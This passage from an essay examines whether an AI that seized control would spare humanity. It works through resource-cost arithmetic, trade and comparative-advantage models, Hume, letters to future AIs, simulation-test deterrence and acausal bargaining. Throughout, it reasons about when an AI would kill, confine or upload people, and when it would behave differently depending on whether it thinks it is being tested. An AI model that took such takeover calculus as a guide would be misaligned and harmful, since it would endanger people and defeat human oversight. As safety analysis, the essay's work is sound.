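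A delay loses galaxies, because the farthest places that anyone setting out today could ever reach are now about 16 billion light years away, and each year's delay takes about one light year off that distance. The volume within reach therefore shrinks each year by about

3 ÷ 16,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

By that measure, a month's delay would lose the AI about 16 trillionths of everything it could ever have. A patient AI willing to give up a trillionth would wait about two days, while one willing to give up a billionth would wait about five years. The difference could therefore decide whether people lived. Christiano reached a similar conclusion without doing this calculation. He thought that if the AI would give up only a trillionth, it mattered whether it might merely store people's brain states and run them later, but if it would give up a billionth, he did not think humans had to die at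 all.

Greenblatt ranks the ways of sparing people by how much of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving Earth would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Moving people into shelters would use less, and would allow the AI to boil the oceans. Scanning everyone's brain and running the minds on computers would use the least, and might take a trillionth or less. An AI with only a trace of concern for people would tend to choose this last option, which many people would call death. Greenblatt also counts it as death, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection.

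An AI would lose far more from delay if it were impatient. One that valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose nearly 1 per cent of the total by waiting a month, so it would need many millions of times more concern than a patient AI to accept the delay. Rivalry also increases the loss. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters, its share falls from a half to a third. Christiano's argument that competition can't remove tiny amounts of kindness works only if kindness requires little sacrifice, which would not be true in a race like this.

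Soares also argues, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI would find it much easier to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person and still use much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for an AI with a finished Dyson sphere, since ten guards per person, each running on a kilowatt, would use 8 × 10¹³ watts, about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

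Early on, guarding against humans would take a larger share of an AI's resources. A trillionth of the power humanity uses today is 20 watts, enough for a light bulb. An AI that plans ahead could draw on what it expects to own later, but then it also has to count the risk of never owning it. If leaving people alive raises its chance of losing everything by one in a million, it gives up a millionth of what it hopes for, and an AI willing to give up only a billionth would kill them. Slight concern is therefore least reliable during a takeover, when people can still fight back. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use few resources to push the risk from humans below one in a billion, but it would have to reach that stage without first killing them.

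### Buying peaches

An agent that cares slightly about something may spend none of its resources on it. One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If the two cost the same, he buys only peaches rather than filling 1 per cent of his pantry with apples.

The difference depends on the shape of the agent's utility. Let *x* be what it spends on its own projects and *y* what it spends on the weak. If its utility is

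*U* = (1 − *k*) log *x* + *k* log *y*,

it will give the weak exactly the share *k*, however rich it becomes. If its utility is instead

*U* = *x* + *ky*,

it will give them nothing whenever *k* is less than 1. Christiano's argument is about agents that behave like the first formula, or like a parliament in which a few members speak for the weak and control a small budget.

Survival is different from fruit, because there is no more of it to gain once everyone is safe. Another reader imagined an AI that loses one unit of utility for every person it kills and gains a thousand for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much utility as giving up eight million stars, so it would leave us the Sun. But it wouldn't necessarily delay its expansion to save us, although the reader thought it would. If a billion galaxies are within reach and each has a hundred billion stars,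 a month's delay loses about 1.6 billion stars, so this AI would wait less than four hours.

The agent might avoid the problem by launching its first probes from the Moon or Mercury, with almost no delay. Otherwise, it would give up only a fixed number of stars to spare the weak, while the number it loses by waiting grows with the size of the universe it hopes to fill. Such an agent would not be persuaded by hearing that it loses only a billionth of the total, because that is a whole galaxy.

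Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring. He was predicting that an AI would actually give up a billionth of what it had, even after learning how much that was. He said that humans often behave like this, and that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is plausible, though nobody has ever had the choice. It also makes slight concern seem more like a rule against killing people who are in the way than a small preference. Such a rule would protect the weak very well, but an AI wouldn't necessarily have one just because it had a hundred assorted wants.

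### The odds of survival

Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a motive exists and is enough. But the 85 per cent includes AIs that would spare people in the hope of a reward from someone else. He puts the chance that an AI would be moved by kindness itself at roughly 50 per cent, which gives about a 40 per cent chance that kindness would save people from industrial expansion.

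Other considerations lower or raise the estimate. The AI might care much more than slightly, which he thinks 30 per cent likely, or it might kill people to win. Altogether, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

One reader accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 1 per cent chance that the AI would care about people for their own sake. He reasoned that developers who could make an AI care in a way that survived superintelligence would also have prevented the takeover. So if an AI does take over, the attempt to make it care probably failed badly. This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on the developers partly succeeding, but Greenblatt relies instead on slight concern arising without much effort, as it did in humans, whom nobody was trying to make kind.

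Soares was not persuaded either. He replied that any weak preference about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that an AI's preferences don't operate separately, each with its own share of resources, so the stronger ones will change what would satisfy the weak one.

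John Clark Levin, writing in 2026, doubts that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity. He compares it to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. A crash kills half the passengers only within a narrow range of speeds and angles, and he thinks an AI would kill half of humanity only within a narrow range of abilities and motives. For billions to die by accident while the rest lived on, the AI would have to care enough to leave survivors but too little to avoid the deaths. He also argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat.

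Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, at 29 per cent. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, and only an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent. His estimate is higher partly because he doesn't trust a rogue AI to weigh galaxies against lives at all. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and that an AI in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

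Levin's point about resistance is strongest against a plan that lets people see disaster coming while they can still act. An AI with slight concern and a secure lead could build the shelters before it touched the oceans. It would have a selfish reason to do so, since people with somewhere to go are less likely to fight. An AI still struggling for control could not safely wait for the shelters to be built.

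## Could weaker beings bargain for their safety?

In the section "Of Justice" of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice. The creatures could own nothing, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". They would have to hand over whatever humans wanted, and only kindness would restrain humans.

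For Hume, justice is a set of rules that people keep because everyone does better when all keep them. He expected it to spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as people saw the benefits of dealing with one another. But people gain nothing by keeping such rules towards creatures that can neither help nor harm them. Hume was writing about what humans would owe these creatures, but his argument also predicts how humans would treat them, and it matches the fifth step of the ant argument. In the inequality *wV* + *B* > *C*, *B* is zero, so the creatures are safe only if humans care about them.

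Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. Europeans had only imagined that Native Americans were too, and had used the idea to throw off all restraint in their treatment of them. He wrote that in many countries men acting together were strong enough to keep women from owning anything, yet women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" through charm and skill. His remarks about women are dated, but they suggest how the weak might bargain. Men wanted women's affection, which nobody can take by force. Weaker beings might be safer if they had something that the strong wanted and could get only from a willing partner.

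### Work that nobody can steal

When someone suggests that a powerful AI would trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, asked why people don't, since ants could do a lot of work worth trading for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, look for leaks behind walls, and chase other insects off crops, as farmers have had them do since about AD 400.

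A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. For that, they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. She assumes that a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, or about 70 grams a day, and that the cafeteria's customers drop less than 50 grams of crumbs.

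People can't force ants to clean pipes, though they can kill the ants and take their dirt. Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants can't understand an offer, and they may not remember a promise for five minutes. Some trade would need only a very small vocabulary. For example, if ants knew that leaving a house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. Humans can understand offers and keep promises, so they wouldn't face this obstacle with an AI that spoke their language.

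Grace is right that the ant analogy misleads here, but correcting it may not help humans much. She admits that AI may eventually do everything humans can, while ants can do things that humans can't. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. But she thinks this might not happen until long after AI becomes very powerful, and that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way.

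However, the strong will never pay the weak more to leave than it would cost to remove them. Ants could hold out for up to $100 worth of honey if an exterminator charges $100, but for only a cent's worth if a machine does the job for a cent. They would also lose their nest either way. The weak in the ant argument would likewise lose their planet, and they could hardly build another with the payment.

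### Bees, dogs and horses

Even animals that people can communicate with rarely get to bargain. Dogs understand many commands and will work for food, but people bred wolves into animals that want to please rather than negotiating with them. Beekeepers calm a hive with smoke, take the honey, replace it with sugar syrup and replace queens that don't suit them. The bees get a home and some protection, so one could call this trade, but only the beekeeper sets the terms.

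An advanced civilisation could do the same to humans more quickly, by editing their genes or by copying the minds of its most willing workers. If weaker beings have something valuable, stronger ones have a reason to keep them, but also to control and redesign them.

Horses show what can happen when weaker beings' labour loses its value. A reader of the essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors did it more cheaply. There are now about 6.65 million horses, and the reader suggests that people keep them because they have come to enjoy riding.

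### Thirty hotdogs and thirty buns

A trading partner can be worse at producing everything and still be worth trading with. The economist David Ricardo showed this principle, called comparative advantage, two centuries ago. Yudkowsky explains it with two invented countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
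| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hotdogs and buns, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so both gain from trade at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog. Yudkowsky sets the price at two buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. This saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

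Now suppose that Freedonia becomes ten times faster at making both. Its lead is still bigger in buns than in hotdogs, so both countries still gain from the same swap. Sylvania saves five hours, as before, but Freedonia now saves only six minutes. If placing the order and checking the hotdogs takes longer than that, Freedonia will stop trading. For machines that think far faster than people, merely waiting for an answer might take longer than the trade saves.

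### When the land is worth more

In the arithmetic, Freedonia either trades with Sylvania or leaves it alone, and the Sylvanians go on existing either way. Yudkowsky tells the story to show that this leaves out another option, since a much stronger Freedonia could take Sylvania's land.

Suppose that the extra land would cut the work Freedonia has to do for its own food by a fraction *f*. Taking the land beats trading when

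26 × (1 − *f*) < 25,

which is true if *f* is more than 1/26, or about 4 per cent. Sylvania could try to save itself with a better offer. At 1.5 buns for a hotdog, it would gain nothing from trade, Freedonia would work only 22 hours, and the land would have to save Freedonia more than 15 per cent to be worth taking. Conquest takes effort too. If it uses up *k* hours over the same period, the land has to save *k* hours more than trade does. But *k* shrinks as the gap in power grows.

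Desperate Sylvanians could offer still more, but they have to eat, which limits how little they can work for. For humans, the need for food and land is largely a need for sunlight. At half a per cent efficiency, crops need 20,000 watts of sunlight to feed one person. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20 per cent would turn that sunlight into 4,000 watts of electricity, enough for four artificial workers that use a kilowatt each. A person would be worth feeding only if the AI valued their work more than the work of all four. If factories could make food with a tenth of the sunlight, the person's work would have to be worth more than two-fifths of one artificial worker's, which is still a lot if that worker is superintelligent. Yudkowsky thinks it would be "rather odd" if people could use Earth's sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence wants than it could make itself.

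*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out a different gap in the argument. The countries in Ricardo's model own themselves and can refuse to trade, so neither can end up worse off than it would be alone, but horses never had that choice. In the essay's hypothetical example, the dictator of England conquers Portugal. He would still use comparative advantage to decide who should make wine and who cloth, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend entirely on what he wanted.

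A conqueror can take labour as well as land. Suppose the Sylvanians can survive on 20 hotdogs and 20 buns, and Freedonia forces them to work the same 50 hours as before. They make 50 hotdogs and keep 20. Freedonia takes the other 30 and spends 13 hours and 20 minutes making 50 buns, 30 for itself and 20 for the Sylvanians. Forced labour saves Freedonia nearly 13 hours, compared with one hour from trade. Freedonia then has a strong reason to keep the Sylvanians alive, but no reason to treat them well.

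Some writers are more hopeful about workers in an economy with advanced AI. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise, and that people who own AIs will spend their gains on things that other people make. It concedes that this is plausible but not mathematically certain. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not whether wages will be enough to live on.

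The hopeful case also assumes that people still own things, which the ant argument puts in doubt. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI will trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but trade gives no extra security to people who don't. In its example, a person can make a hundred cat videos a day. If the universe lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize the person's resources even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. If the universe lasted longer, the AI would accept even worse odds.

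### Somebody stronger still

A third party might provide the guarantee. In Berlin, the developer left a wood ant nest alone because the city could punish damage to it. An advanced civilisation may face nobody more powerful today, but it can't be sure that it never will.

Several people have written letters to future AIs that appeal to this kind of self-interest. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, offers "several instrumental reasons" not to exterminate humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) updated a 2023 letter by James Miller and colleagues, hoping it would end up in AI training data. According to the letter, an AI might one day meet powerful aliens who judge it by how it treated humans, or another AI that is loyal to people might be hiding from it. The AI might also want others to respect its property, and sparing humans would be a sign that it respects theirs.

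A civilisation that destroyed a weaker one would find it hard to hide what it had done. Humans, for example, have been sending out radio signals for about a century. The signals have already passed some 12,000 stars, assuming the density of stars near the Sun, and nothing the destroyer sent could overtake them. Aliens a thousand light years away with good enough instruments would start to receive them in about 900 years and would notice if they stopped.

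Even a very small risk of punishment could matter. If sparing humans means giving up a billionth of everything a civilisation hopes to own, it has reason enough to spare them if harming them carries a risk of more than one in a billion of losing everything. But sparing them is also risky, because the survivors might build a rival, or a powerful neighbour might see humanity as a future menace and want it gone. The choice depends on the difference between the two risks, and nobody can estimate a difference as small as one in a billion.

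Incentives may favour the weak. Any civilisation that isn't sure of being the strongest would benefit from a custom of sparing weaker ones, and few would benefit from a custom of destroying them. But powerful civilisations may judge a possible partner mainly by how it treats its equals. Human governments, for example, don't usually refuse to trade with a country because it slaughters animals. An AI that wanted only to look trustworthy could also keep a few thousand humans alive and take the rest of the planet.

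Chakrabarti has another argument, which applies only to AI. An AI that expands between the stars will have to create agents too far away to control, because no order can travel faster than light. The agents' goals may drift until they threaten the AI that made them. By sparing its own makers, the AI would help to establish a norm that protects makers, including itself. This works only if its creations see themselves as bound by the same norm. An AI that could design them would probably find it more reliable to build in restraint towards their maker directly.

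### A world that might be a test

The strong might also suspect that somebody is already watching them. David Matolcsi develops a version of this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and traces it to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Suppose humans one day build a superintelligence that shares their goals and settle a large part of the universe. They could then run many simulations of societies about to build AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over.

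An AI in such a simulation passes the test if it leaves the people alone and rewrites itself so that it can never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The humans outside then give it ten real planets to use as it likes. If it fails, the most it can expect is a computer to run on. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in the test, so it has a selfish reason to behave as if it were.

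Let *p* be the probability that the AI gives to being in one of these simulations. If it passes the test, it gains ten planets in that case and gives up one planet otherwise, so passing is worthwhile when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

or when *p* is more than 1/11. Sparing people would also delay the AI, and Matolcsi estimates that waiting a year would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach. A reward of a ten-millionth would keep the threshold at 1/11, and he thinks enough people would be willing to pay that. *Alignment by default* likewise argues that sparing humans takes so little that an AI might do it on a slight suspicion of being in a simulation.

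Matolcsi would reduce the payment for each person the AI killed, and would give only two planets to an AI that kept people's minds running on computers but let their bodies die. He doesn't expect this to make a takeover safe. He writes that an AI in a hurry to win might not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might well bomb the United States. It might also refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it had never seen.

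Soares asks why an AI should expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than something else. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would have more reason than most to simulate the moment when humans built AI. That seems right, but the reply is much weaker for aliens, because those who arrive here after a million years of their own history would have no equally obvious candidate for who might be testing them.

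### Deals between strangers who never meet

Matolcsi regards his proposal as basically a form of acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without ever interacting because they can predict each other. For example, two strangers sit in sealed rooms, each with a button that takes $1 from whoever presses it and gives the other $10. Neither ever learns what the other did. But if each can predict the other accurately, each can decide to press only if the other is someone who presses on the same condition. Both then press and end up $9 richer.

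In the same way, humanity might succeed in some possible worlds and lose to an AI in others. Humans would give a few planets to the goals of the AI that might have beaten them, in return for the AI leaving Earth to humans in the worlds where it won. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both kinds of world may really exist, as branches that split at chance events.

Aliens could reason in a similar way. A civilisation that doesn't yet know whether it will be strong or weak would agree to give up a billionth of its wealth if it is strong, in return for being spared if it is weak. But by the time it meets anybody weaker, it knows that it is the strong one and would be better off keeping the wealth. Decision theorists compare this to a man stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. He therefore wants to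 be someone who will pay, but once he is in town he would be better off keeping the money. Decision theorists disagree about whether paying is rational, and nobody knows which view powerful civilisations would take.

Matolcsi wrote his post partly in reply to Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares accepts that a superintelligence might make acausal deals but denies that this makes it friendly. He argues that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will deal with anyone who can get it more paperclips and take apart everyone else.

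Soares also argues that the weak can make such a deal only if their choice depends on what the AI will later do. Suppose people offer to release an AI in return for half the universe, but can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one. They will release either kind, and the treacherous one will keep the whole universe, so an AI gains nothing by being honest. People who could read an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference would probably understand minds well enough to build a kind AI, so they wouldn't need to bargain.

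This is a strong argument against deals that depend on people reading an AI's mind today. Matolcsi's proposal largely avoids it, because humanity's descendants would have superintelligent help and could watch what the AI did. He also asks for one planet instead of half the universe. In the comments, Soares therefore turned to whether the humans who succeeded would have enough resources to keep their side of the deal.

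If humanity had a probability *p* of success, then to buy a share *c* of the AI's universe it must offer at least *c*(1 − *p*)/*p* of its own. This assumes that the AI simply wants as much as it can get, averaged over both kinds of world. Suppose that sparing Earth takes a billionth of the AI's universe:

| Humanity's chance of success | Share of its own universe it must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | a billionth |
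| 1 in 10 | nine billionths |
| 1 in a million | a tenth of a per cent |
| 1 in a billion | practically everything |

Running more simulations may not improve these terms. One commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objected that an AI that had won could run its own simulations, in which young AIs do well by ignoring humans. He expected the weak to get a share proportional to their chance of having won, which might be enough to keep humanity alive for a billion years or only one.

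Soares thought humanity's chance of success could be far below one in a billion. If humanity were 75 coin tosses away from success, there would be about 4 × 10²² doomed worlds for each one that survived, and the survivors could hardly buy one star for each doomed world even if they gave up everything. Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt answered that chance events determine who is born and who falls ill, so small accidents must change the odds by more than that. Soares agreed that 75 lucky tosses would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, but he had meant the figure for people about to die. He added that humans in worlds that split from ours long ago would have a vast number of doomed populations to rescue and no special attachment to ours.

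They would also have to want to make the trade. Matolcsi worries that after a million safe years he might no longer care to give up ten planets for one, so he wants to promise now. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that nothing Matolcsi says today can bind his future self, just as a child can't bind the adult he becomes to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thought that an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. This kind of deal requires somebody with planets to spare to care about humans, though the AI doesn't have to.

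Soares thinks that if anyone does pay, it is more likely to be aliens whom the AI meets in this universe. An AI that had killed everyone might keep records of people's brains in case those aliens wanted to buy them. Kind aliens might bring the people back to life, while others might alter them to suit their own tastes. The AI would have no reason to prefer either kind of buyer.
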